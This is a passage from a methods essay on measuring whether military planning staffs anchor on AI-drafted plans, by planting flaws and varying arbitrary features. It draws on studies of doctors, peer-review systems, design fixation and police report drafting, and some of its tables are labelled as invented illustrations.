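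*Accelerating Decision-Making*, an account in Small Wars Journal by the organisers of another of the college's wargames, describes a staff changing its mind. The AI estimated that a friendly battalion would keep 75% of its combat power while reducing a larger enemy force to 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The AI cited the fully available air and artillery support, which the officers had unconsciously discounted. They reran the turn with weaker support, saw friendly strength fall to between 55% and 70%, and concluded that the first result had been sound.

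That correction may have been justified. But the rerun came from the same AI, so it showed that the results were consistent, not that they were right. A second staff could have received only the reminder about air and artillery support, without the AI's estimate. If that staff had reached a similar figure, the reminder would explain the change of mind. If it had stayed well below 75%, the estimate would be the more likely cause.

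*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports the most carefully controlled trial of a course-of-action assistant. The researchers worked for the simulation company CAE and for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience, rather than military staffs, who protected a simulated site against intruders and other hazards. Each did four runs, with few or many threats and with or without an AI assistant that suggested the next step. The order of the runs varied between participants according to a Latin square, a scheme that gives each condition a turn in each position. In the runs without AI, the assistant's window stayed on the screen but was inactive, which kept the display similar.

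The assistant produced no measurable gain. When there were many threats, participants resolved 41% of them with the assistant and 42% without it, and they investigated fewer with it (67%, against 84% without). Eye-tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, though they typically asked it only one or so real questions per run.

None of these figures shows whether participants followed the assistant's suggestions, because someone who followed them all could have scored the same as someone who ignored them all. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have been unhelpful, that participants may not have carried them out, or that the task may have been too simple to need them. A researcher might still be able to use the logs to compare each suggestion with the unit the participant sent next, then feed the events from the runs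 without AI into the assistant to see how often participants had made the same choice unprompted. That baseline would probably be high, because nearly every threat called for sending a suitable unit and leaving it there. Participants could also keep using the assistant's approach after losing access to it. Varying the order spreads this carry-over across the conditions but doesn't remove it, and ten people can't be divided evenly among the four orders of a Latin square.

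In a German experiment, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, 2025) randomly assigned soldiers to work with or without AI. The soldiers had thirty minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI tool that searched and summarised the articles, and fifteen had the same interface with its AI functions switched off. The AI group's answers were closer to those of experienced analysts. But the soldiers worked alone, and the tool answered questions instead of drafting a plan.

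Two of the questions could have measured the tool's influence directly. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed. The correct answer was none, but the AI search always looked for an answer in the articles, and it got both questions wrong. Counting how many soldiers in each group gave the tool's wrong answers would have shown how often its users adopted its mistakes, with the other group as the baseline. Nitzl and colleagues instead scored answers by how close they were to the experts' answers.

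Nobody has yet used random assignment like theirs with staffs like those at Fort Leavenworth, where groups of officers already plan in parallel. For a first study, the college would need to choose some of the groups by lot and give them the same AI draft at the start of the three days of planning.

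## Planting flaws in drafts and tracing which survive

Planting a flaw in an AI draft, such as sending a column of tanks over a bridge too weak for them, helps distinguish anchoring from good judgment. If several staffs receive the same draft and their plans end up close to it, the draft may have been good and the staffs right to follow it. A flaw that survives into their plans is much harder to explain that way, because it would make any plan worse.

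### Choosing the flaws

The simplest flaw is a broken constraint. For example, the draft sends 65-tonne tanks over a bridge rated at 40 tonnes, or moves a battalion farther than its fuel allows. A draft can also contradict the commander's intent, the short statement of what the commander wants to achieve, for example by shelling a bridge that the commander wants intact. It can rely on outdated intelligence, for example by placing the enemy's artillery at the position in Monday's report when Wednesday's report gives a new one. Or it can omit something essential, such as a plan to evacuate the wounded.

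The staff must be able to catch the flaw from the documents it has. If no document gives the bridge's load limit, sending the tanks across is a reasonable decision. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether language models acting as reviewers would catch planted errors. Alharbi followed this rule when planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to an AI conference. For example, Alharbi changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times but left the correct figure in the results. Alharbi also checked that a reviewer could detect each error and froze the answer key.

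In a staff exercise, the correct figure belongs in a different document, such as the engineers' annex. If the draft contained both figures, a careful proofreader could find the flaw without thinking about the plan.

A staff should also be able to correct the flaw without giving up the draft's main idea. Suppose the draft proposes a sound attack from the north but sends the tanks over the weak bridge when there is a stronger one two kilometres away. The staff can keep the attack and change the bridge. Without another crossing, it would have to abandon the attack to correct the mistake, and might be slow to do so for reasons unrelated to the draft.

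It is harder to make planted flaws resemble the mistakes that language models make. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) review software engineers' decades of experience with planting errors in programs. People tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and they never think of some kinds that arise naturally. Good practice is to start from a list of known error types and how often each occurs.

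Such a list is easy to make for AI drafts. The experimenter can have the model write fifty drafts for similar missions, ask experts to mark the mistakes, and plant the same kinds in similar proportions. If one of the fifty already contains a suitable mistake, the experimenter can use that draft as it is. The list can also include the errors that the brigade staff caught at Fort Polk, but not only those, because it would then lack the errors that are hard to catch.

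### Testing the flaws before the exercise

Independent experts should confirm that each planted flaw is a real flaw. They should work separately, and the experimenter should mix the planted passages with sound ones, because an expert who expects a mistake in every passage will probably find one. The experimenter should drop any flaw the experts disagree about. The poor route in the flight-planning experiment would probably have passed this test.

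The experts should also grade each flaw's severity, because planted flaws can differ in how much they matter. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant contradictions in AI conference papers. When they chose the sentences to contradict at random, some contradictions affected a paper's central claim and others only a minor detail. They then had a model map how each paper's claims and evidence supported one another, and graded each contradiction by its distance from a main claim. The AI review systems they tested generally caught fewer contradictions as that distance grew.

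The equivalent for a plan is to count how many other decisions depend on the flawed one. A wrong choice of bridge affects the route, the timetable and the artillery plan, while a misnamed assembly area may affect nothing else. The experts can also judge what would happen if the flaw reached the battlefield, from a short delay to mission failure.

The flaw also has to read naturally. When people rated 50 of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues had planted, they found that 34% did not flow from one sentence to the next, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Awkward wording can draw attention to the altered passage, which makes a planted error easier to find than a real one. Teo and colleagues' review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, but on withdrawn papers with real mistakes, it raised a problem similar to the known one only 26% of the time. Unnatural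 wording may explain part of this gap, but so may the difference in field, since the system was built for machine learning and most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics.

The experimenter can check a draft for such breaks by showing officers outside the study a mix of original and altered paragraphs and asking which were altered. If they do no better than guessing, the flaw is well hidden. If they keep picking out the altered paragraph, it may help to have the model rewrite the whole paragraph around the false figure.

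A flaw can also be too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers and had to discard the first set of errors because they were too basic to challenge the AI models. A pilot test in which a few officers look for mistakes would reveal the same problem. If they all find the weak bridge within five minutes, hardly any staff will keep it, even if the draft influences them in other ways. If none of them finds it in an hour, its survival would show little about whether staffs examine drafts.

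### Following each flaw through the plan

Three or four flaws are probably enough for one draft. A staff that finds one mistake may search the rest of the draft more carefully, so ten flaws would turn the exercise into a search for errors. The experimenter could prepare six flaws and randomly choose three for each staff's draft. Each flaw would then appear with different ones, so a very obvious mistake wouldn't always make the same two others easier to find. The experimenter must tell the staffs about all the flaws before they leave, so that no officer takes the false load limit back to a real unit.

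The experimenter should save every version of the plan, including the first courses of action, the versions before and after the wargame, and the final order. If the tanks are still on the weak bridge on the second day and the staff moves them during the wargame, the final order will look sound, although the staff worked from a bad assumption for two days. The saved versions also help to sort each flaw into one of four outcomes:

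- **Unnoticed:** the flaw is in the final plan and nobody mentioned it.
- **Noticed but kept:** an officer identified the problem, but the staff left the plan as it was.
- **Corrected:** the staff identified the problem and fixed it.
- **Removed by chance:** the flaw disappeared for an unrelated reason, for example because the commander moved the attack to another part of the river.

The experimenter can't tell from the versions alone whether the staff corrected a flaw or removed it by chance, so they also need recordings of the discussions or notes on why the staff made each change. Alharbi counted an error as detected only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. The same rule works for a staff, so an officer who says only that the crossing feels risky wouldn't be credited with noticing the load limit.

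A staff could also remove every flaw by throwing the draft away. Litvak's figures show a milder version of this problem. GPT-5.5, without extra reasoning, made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking, made 227 comments and caught 52. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right, so GPT-5.5 may have scored higher partly because it criticises more readily. The experimenter should therefore also track a few sound passages, because a staff that deletes sound and flawed passages at the same rate is rejecting the draft without checking it.

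### Excess survival

The survival rate of a flaw is the share of final plans that still contain it, whether the staffs overlooked it or kept it knowingly. Some staffs would have made the same mistake with no draft at all, so the experimenter subtracts their share:

excess survival = survival rate with the draft − rate of the same mistake without a draft

These are D and B from the earlier formula, applied to a mistake. Judging a draft on its merits can't make a staff more likely to overload a bridge, so M can't be higher than B, and all of the excess counts as anchoring. The exception is a staff that noticed the flaw and had a good reason to keep it, for example that its engineers could strengthen the bridge overnight. Experts should read those cases one by one.

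In the invented results below, 20 staffs received a draft with all four flaws and 20 received no draft.

| Planted flaw | Unnoticed | Noticed but kept | Corrected | Removed by chance | Survival with draft | Same mistake without draft | Excess survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks on a weak bridge | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Shelling a bridge the commander wants | 4 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
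| Outdated artillery position | 11 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| No evacuation of the wounded | 13 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

Of the planted flaws, the missing evacuation plan survives most often, but it is the weakest evidence of anchoring because most staffs without a draft also forgot to plan for evacuation. A study that reported only survival rates would have ranked it first. The weak bridge survives in fewer plans but is stronger evidence, because staffs without the draft seldom made that mistake.

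The calculation still includes the three staffs that removed the weak bridge from their plans by chance, because some of the staffs without a draft also avoided the mistake only by crossing elsewhere.

### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

The closest published experiment comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each doctor's edits removed them.

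Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed the symptoms of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. A military draft could easily contain similar mistakes, such as a wrong unit designation, an old enemy position or a missed warning of an attack.

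Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% left each error in place, at least 20% must have edited the draft without removing the error. Using the amount of editing to measure checking would have overstated how well those doctors checked the drafts.

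These survival rates are high, but the experiment had no group of doctors who wrote replies without drafts, so nobody can calculate excess survival from it. The missing baseline hardly matters for the misspelled medication, because few doctors would make the same typing error on their own. It matters a great deal for the case of the sick child, where 15 of the 20 doctors reportedly failed to flag the error. If 40% of doctors working without a draft had also taken the illness for a stomach bug, the excess would be 35 percentage points instead of 75.

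Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in the simulation may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. But four of the 18 drafts (22%) were bad, which is probably a higher share than in practice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which about 7% of GPT-4's replies to hypothetical cancer patients risked severe harm or death. The two studies define a bad draft differently, but if serious errors are rarer in practice than in the simulation, doctors may be less alert to them in practice.

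In practice, though, doctors can ignore the drafts. In two of the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 12% (English and colleagues) and 20% (Garcia and colleagues) of them. The doctors in the simulation had the task of reviewing and editing drafts, which makes them more like a staff whose commander has ordered it to start from the AI's plan than one that can leave the draft unread.

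### Flaws of omission

Litvak made the planted errors harder to catch by deleting text from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. The best AI system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration information and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission.

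An inserted mistake is there on the page for a reader to doubt, but a reader can only notice an omission by knowing what ought to be there. This should make omissions hard for people too, although the evidence is mixed. In the patient-message experiment, only five doctors flagged the draft's failure to consider ketoacidosis, but no more than seven caught any of the other errors. (The published figures don't quite agree. If 15 doctors missed this error and at least 13 missed each of the others, the average must be at least 67.5%, slightly above the 66.6% that PcMED Project gives.)

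A spreadsheet experiment by Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, even suggests the opposite. Sixty-five people looked for 15 planted errors and caught 37% on average. The error they caught most often, at 58%, was a formula that left out a variable. But someone checking a formula has a short list of the variables it needs, while a staff reading a twenty-page draft may have no list of everything a river crossing requires.

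An experimenter who plants an omission should make sure the staff's documents show that the missing item is needed. If the order from higher headquarters requires an evacuation plan, for example, leaving it out of the final plan is clearly a mistake, and the scorers don't have to decide whether a good staff would have thought of it. The experimenter also needs to measure how often staffs working without a draft leave out the same item, because they can forget it on their own.

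### Estimating the flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones a draft contains. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, compares his idea to how biologists estimate the size of a fish population. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. The share of tagged fish in the next catch is roughly the share of the population they tagged.

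Suppose an experimenter plants 10 flaws in an AI draft. A staff checks it and finds 6 of them, along with 9 mistakes that the model made itself. If planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, the staff has found 60% of each:

6 / 10 = 9 / N, so N = 15

The draft therefore had about 15 natural flaws, and 6 are still in it. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the staff had found 5 of the planted flaws, the estimate would be 18, and if they had found 7, it would be about 13.

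The larger problem is the assumption that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the planted flaws are simple arithmetic mistakes, while many of the natural ones are poor judgements about the enemy. The staff finds 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the natural ones. If it found 9 natural flaws, the draft had 30, and 21 remain. Applying the 60% rate to both kinds would give an estimate of only 6 remaining. According to Aurigemma and Panko, roughly this happened in software, where estimates from planted errors worked for errors that were easy to find and failed for hard ones.

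In their own experiment, however, Aurigemma and Panko found that students caught errors other students had made naturally in spreadsheets at rates comparable to those in studies with planted errors. In an earlier study by Nixon and O'Hara, the best automatic checker caught 84% of planted errors, but the two that Aurigemma and Panko tried were almost useless on natural ones. The tools were different, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference. Still, there is more reason to doubt a planted-error score for an AI reviewer than one for a human staff.

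The experimenter can improve the estimate by sorting the flaws by difficulty and estimating each group separately, which the 1977 report also models. Suppose 5 of the 10 planted flaws were obvious and the staff found them all, while the other 5 were subtle and it found one. Of the 9 natural flaws it found, 5 were obvious and 4 subtle. That implies 5 obvious natural flaws and 20 subtle ones, or 25 in all instead of 15. However, the figure of 20 depends on a single planted flaw that the staff happened to find, so the experimenter would need to plant many more subtle ones.

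Researchers can also estimate the number of mistakes in a draft without planting any, by having two panels of experts independently list the mistakes they find. If one panel finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. This avoids the problem of unrealistic planted flaws, but if some mistakes are hard for everyone to find, both panels will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

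Although these totals don't measure anchoring, they help a commander judge how much harm it could do, since copying a draft with 25 flaws is worse than copying one with five.

### Squirrels in police reports

Some police departments already routinely plant errors in AI drafts. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into each draft, such as a sentence saying that an international spy network was a group of highly trained squirrels. Officers can't submit the report or copy the text until they have removed these sentences. The errors appear only after an officer has decided to use the draft, so they don't affect that decision.

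The setting has not been popular. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies told the company they wouldn't use it. In Colorado, Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* found that the Frederick and Wheat Ridge police departments had the setting on and that Arvada and Westminster had switched it off.

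The absurd sentences are of little use for measurement. The software blocks any report that still contains one, so their survival rate is zero by design, unless the block fails. An officer can also look for the absurd sentence without checking the facts. During a demonstration for Westword in Arvada, the program wrote "bank pen" for a stolen-car victim's vape pen and misspelled her surname. The officer caught both errors, which are the kind that matter, but looking for an absurd sentence would not have helped him find them.

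Axon also offers a safeguard that requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft. Moving words around counts toward this total, but removing the absurd sentences doesn't. The doctors who edited their replies but left the errors in would have met a rule like this, even though their edits made no one safer.

A staff study could still plant one error of this kind to check whether anyone read the draft. The error should be harmless and less absurd than a squirrel, which would make the officers realise that someone had tampered with the text. A repeated paragraph would work. If a staff keeps both copies in its final plan, the other flaws probably survived more because the officers didn't read the draft than because they judged it too favourably.

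Police use also shows why a study has to save successive versions of each draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, reported in 2025 that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor any later one, so outsiders couldn't tell how often officers corrected the AI's errors. EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times. The 2026 guide describes a new option to keep the original draft, but the program still doesn't save the edited versions, and the stored original leaves out the planted sentences. A researcher could compare that original with the final report, much as Axon does in an analysis described in its *FAQ* (2025), but couldn't see when an officer made each correction or whether it was deliberate.

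### Haste and ignorance

A flaw may survive only because the staff was rushed or didn't know how much a tank weighs. According to Aurigemma and Panko, people in laboratory studies miss 20% to 50% of the errors planted in spreadsheets, even when finding them is their only task. A 40% survival rate for the weak bridge is therefore unremarkable by itself.

The no-draft arm answers part of the objection. Staffs without a draft have the same deadline and, on average, the same knowledge, so if haste or ignorance were enough to put tanks on the weak bridge, they would do it as often as staffs with the draft. In the invented table they did it 10% of the time, against 40% with the draft. A rushed staff that copies a mistake it would not have made alone has still moved towards the draft without good reason, which is anchoring as defined here, even if the cause was poor reading rather than overrating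 the AI.

The comparison can overstate anchoring when staffs without a draft never face the decision. Suppose most of them choose the stronger bridge because it is closer to their objective. They avoid the mistake without knowing anything about load limits, while equally ignorant staffs with the draft overload the weak bridge. Some of the extra errors among staffs with the draft would then come from ignorance that the draft exposed, rather than from anchoring. The experimenter can reduce this problem by putting the weak bridge on the obvious route, so that nearly every staff has to consider it.

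The cause still matters to a commander, who would allow more time if it was haste and add an engineer to the staff if it was ignorance. To help tell the two apart, the experimenter can ask the officers what the bridge can carry and what a tank weighs. These questions have to wait until the officers hand in the final plan, because asking earlier would give the flaw away. If the officers know both numbers and sent the tanks across anyway, they had the knowledge and didn't use it.

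To test the effect of haste, the experimenter can give half the staffs in each arm twice as long. Suppose the flaw appears in 60% of plans made from the draft and 20% of those made without one after one day, and in 35% and 10% after two days. The difference falls from 40 points to 25, so the extra day reduces the draft's effect by less than half.

Another group of staffs can receive the same flawed draft with orders to list its mistakes before planning. If they find the weak bridge almost every time, the other staffs could have found it too but didn't look. The flaw was hard to see if this group misses it nearly as often as the others. Alharbi tried something similar with two AI reviewers, both well behind the best models of 2026. Telling them to verify a paper's claims raised their detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%, so some of the misses came from not checking, but they still missed most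 of the errors.

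## Giving drafts arbitrary features

A planted flaw works only where experts agree that something is a mistake, and many choices that shape a plan have no wrong answer. A brigade might do equally well attacking from the north or the south, taking a town before or after blocking the road behind it, keeping one battalion or two in reserve, or spending one day or three on the first phase. Where experts consider two such options equally good, the choice between them can serve as an arbitrary feature.

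Giving drafts arbitrary features relies less on judgments of quality than any other way of measuring anchoring. Researchers have to show beforehand that the options are about equally good, but nobody has to decide which final plan is better.

### Two drafts that differ in one choice

The experimenter writes a complete draft that crosses a river at the northern ford, then makes a second version that crosses at the southern one. Nothing else changes except what follows from the ford, such as the approach roads. Half the staffs, chosen by lot, receive each version. The effect is:

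P(plan crosses north, given the northern draft) − P(plan crosses north, given the southern draft)

Suppose 8 of 10 staffs with the northern draft cross north, and 3 of 10 with the southern draft do. The effect is 80% − 30%, or 50 percentage points. (If the drafts had no influence, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.)

This comparison also gets around M, the unobservable share of staffs that would choose the northern ford on its merits. The river is the same for both groups, so if neither draft contains a better argument than the other, M is the same too, and subtracting one group from the other removes it:

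(80 − M) − (30 − M) = 50

A no-draft arm is optional, but it shows how much of the 50-point difference comes from each draft. If half the staffs without a draft cross north, the northern draft raised that share by 30 points and the southern draft lowered it by 20. The difference between the two drafts combines both effects, so it will usually be larger than either draft's effect measured against no draft. Anyone comparing studies needs to check which of these measures each study reports.

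Eight plans from the northern group and seven from the southern group keep the draft's ford, so the survival rate is 15 of 20, or 75%. If staffs ignored the drafts, the rate would average 50% however popular the northern ford was, because a staff that preferred it would be as likely to receive a draft using the southern ford as one using the northern. This baseline holds only if every staff uses one of the two fords. If some cross by helicopter, the experimenter should calculate the effect separately for each ford.

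### Numbers and the anchoring index

A staff can also follow a draft part of the way, for example by lengthening a phase without adopting the draft's figure. Suppose half the drafts give phase one 24 hours and the other half give it 72. The median final plan allows 36 hours in the first group and 60 in the second. The anchoring index, a measure from the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, divides the difference between the plans by the difference between the drafts:

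(60 − 36) / (72 − 24) = 24 / 48 = 0.5

An index of 0 means that the drafts' numbers made no difference to the typical plan, and 1 means that the plan moved by the full distance between those numbers. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after the number 10 and 45% after 65, so the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes judges whose sentences differed by almost 8 months depending on whether a non-expert had demanded 34 months or 12, which gives nearly the same index, about 8/22.

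Staffs can behave differently and still produce the same index. With ten staffs in each group, a median of 36 hours could mean that all ten moved halfway from 48 hours towards the draft's 24, or that five copied the draft exactly and the other five wrote 48. A commander would respond differently to these two results, so a study should publish every staff's number beside the index.

The experimenter also has to choose the two values. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Staffs that plan without a draft can serve as the calibration group. If 24 and 72 hours are the 15th and 85th percentiles of their plans, staffs choose both figures without being prompted. With only ten such staffs, though, each percentile would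 depend on one or two plans.

Percentiles also make different features comparable. Suppose 36 hours is at the 30th percentile of the no-draft plans and 60 hours is at the 70th. The drafts then moved the typical plan by 40 percentile points. The experimenter can average that with a result for the size of the reserve, even though one feature is measured in hours and the other in soldiers.

It is safer to use arbitrary numbers for decisions, such as the length of a phase, than for estimates, such as how long the enemy will take to react. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant numbers had large effects on doctors' judgements but did not change their choice of treatment. A staff might likewise adopt the draft's estimate of the enemy's reaction time and still make the same plan.

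### Testing for indifference

The design requires experts to be indifferent between the fords, even though subtracting removes M when one ford is better. If the northern ford were clearly better, the southern draft would contain a planted flaw, and experts would have to judge quality again. If experts were divided, staffs might follow either draft because it contained a good argument they had missed, and part of the effect would be justified.

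The first test uses a panel of experienced planners who take no other part in the study. Each planner compares two complete drafts, one with each option. The drafts need to be complete because the rest of a draft can favour one option. For example, if the bridging company is waiting in the north, the northern ford is better even if the fords look equal on the map. Half the panel should read the northern version first.

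The panel can rate both versions on the criteria a commander would use to compare courses of action. A training example in Marine Corps University's *6-5 COA C&D Injects* lists speed, simplicity, weather, risk, timing and how well the force is placed for what comes next. The experimenter should also ask each expert which version they would choose and how much they would mind having the other. An even vote isn't enough to show that the experts are indifferent, because six might strongly favour the north and six the south.

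A small panel can't prove that two options are equal. Suppose twelve experts rate both drafts on a ten-point scale, the average difference is exactly zero, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The true average difference could still be almost a point in either direction. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and drop any feature if the panel's ratings can't rule out a difference that large.

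The second test is to see which crossing staffs choose without a draft. If five of ten cross north and five cross south, the choice suits the study well. If nine cross north, the panel may have overlooked something, or staffs may take the northern ford out of habit. If the reason is habit, the feature is still usable, but the northern draft can hardly raise a share of 90%, so nearly all of the measured effect must come from the southern draft. These staffs may also find a third crossing that the experimenter hadn't thought of.

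Indifference between two values is harder to establish when the values are numbers. A panel may readily accept either 40 or 50 hours for phase one but object to 24 or 72, and the closer the two values are, the harder any effect is to detect. Giving the mission a loose deadline helps, because the longer phase then has no disadvantage.

### Several features in one draft

A draft contains many choices, and an experimenter who varies only one of them wastes most of what a staff could reveal. In a factorial design, the experimenter varies several features independently, so that every combination occurs equally often. Four features with two versions each make 16 different drafts. With 16 staffs, each can receive a different one, and all 16 contribute to the result for every feature. These results are invented:

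| Feature | First version | Second version | Plans with the first version when the draft had it | Plans with the first version when the draft had the second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis of attack | North | South | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 50 points |
| Order of tasks | Town, then road | Road, then town | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 25 points |
| Reserve | One battalion | Two battalions | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 62.5 points |
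| Names of phase lines | Colours | Cities | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 100 points |

Phase lines are lines on the map that units report crossing, and whether they are named after colours or cities makes no difference to the battle. Every staff sensibly kept the draft's names. If the experimenter averaged all four rows, this harmless copying would raise the result from 46 points to 59.

To separate labels from features that shape the operation, the experimenter can ask whether changing the feature would change what any unit does, or when. Headings, fonts and the operation's name are labels by this test. But calling the northern attack the "main effort" shapes the operation, because it gives that attack first call on artillery and supplies. Labels are still worth recording separately, because they show whether a staff worked from the draft's text at all.

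The panel has to check combinations as well as single features. For example, an attack from the north with one battalion in reserve may be sound, while the same attack from the south needs two. In that case, the experimenter should either change the scenario or treat the direction of attack and the size of the reserve as one feature.

Sixteen staffs with three features that matter give 48 choices, but these aren't independent, because a staff that follows the draft on one choice may follow it on the others too. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had the same problem with 129 students who each accepted or rejected eight AI suggestions for improving their own writing. They analysed all 1,032 decisions together with a model that allowed some students to accept suggestions more readily than others. The students did differ a good deal, and staffs probably would too.

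### How design researchers count copied features

Engineering design researchers have been counting copied features since Jansson and Smith's experiments in 1991. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes the method. Designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car or a measuring cup for blind people, and some also received a picture of an existing solution. Those who saw the picture tended to repeat its key features, even when told to avoid them. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. The features were planted flaws, some of which contradicted the brief, but the counting works equally well for arbitrary features.

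In *Design fixation*, Jansson and Smith presented the picture on the pretext that it showed the required format. A staff study could do the same by giving one more group of staffs the draft purely as an example of layout. If their plans still use the draft's ford, the draft's influence doesn't depend on anyone having recommended it.

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, turned the count into a score. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design twenty minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot. Everyone saw an example character in which the researchers had identified 14 features. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of these appeared in each sketch:

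fixation score = features repeated from the example / features in the example

Twenty participants worked without help, twenty could search for images online, and twenty could use an AI image generator. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the example's features without help, 33% with image search and 35% with the generator. All three groups saw the example, so the 24% isn't a baseline for working without a draft. The experiment measured copying from a character that people had designed, not from the AI's own images.

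In Perttula and Liikkanen's *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (2006), sixteen engineering students invented devices for watering house plants. Half of them first saw four examples, one of which pumped water from a separate tank. A separate tank appeared in 55% of that group's ideas and in 47% of the ideas from students who had seen no examples. Without the second figure as a baseline, the first would have looked like heavy copying. None of the solutions in the examples was significantly more common among the students who had seen them.

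The experiment had eight students in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and students were told not to replicate the examples. Across 43 design studies, *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) found that examples did lead people to produce more related ideas.

Most of this research tests individuals. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013) gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams, which are closer to a military staff. Crilly and Cardoso's open questions include the role of groups, what a proper control group would be, and whether participants who see an example guess the experiment's purpose. They also raise the possibility of redrawing all the designs in one style before anyone rates them. The military equivalent is to retype every plan into the same template so that raters can't recognise the draft's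 layout.

If the draft's arbitrary features are chosen at random, the experimenter can count how many of them each plan shares with the draft the staff received, and how many it shares with a mirror-image draft in which every arbitrary choice is reversed. Staffs that ignored the draft would, on average, match both equally well, so the mirror image provides a baseline. The count includes only features the experimenter listed in advance, whereas similarity scoring compares whole plans.

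### The draft's choice as evidence

The main objection to this design is that a staff may have good reason to follow an arbitrary choice. Suppose the officers can't tell which ford is better but believe that the AI tool picks the better of two options 70% of the time. Once they see a draft that uses the northern ford, they should think there is a 70% chance that this ford is better, so crossing there is sensible. They are mistaken about this draft, because the experimenter chose its ford by lot, but they can't know that.

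Officers have some grounds for such a belief, because the best AI tool in DASH-3 nearly always produced viable courses of action. That record is a reason to trust that the northern crossing would work, but much weaker evidence that it is better than the southern one, which the same tool might also have proposed and which would also have counted as viable.

A real tool's choice may also be partly random. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gave five models the same crisis repeatedly and found that their recommendations varied in far more than wording. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. A staff can check its own tool by asking for ten drafts of the same plan. If five cross north and five cross south, the staff can learn almost nothing from the ford in any single draft. If all ten cross north,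 the tool may be responding to something in the situation, or it may just tend to choose north.

Staffs may also keep the draft's choice because changing it takes time. Moving the attack to the other ford might mean two hours spent redoing routes, timetables and artillery plans. If the fords are equally good, that work would not improve the plan, and the staff is right to leave it alone.

Equal options make both parts of the objection stronger, because even a faint hint or ten minutes of extra work can settle a tie. A draft could therefore shift a choice that doesn't matter by 50 points and barely affect one that does. The experimenter can test this by giving the draft's option a small, known disadvantage in some arms. If staffs keep a ford that adds ten minutes to the crossing but abandon one that adds an hour, the draft mostly settles ties. If they keep it even at an hour, the draft's effect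 is more serious. This test again requires some judgement of quality, but only about differences that the experimenter created.

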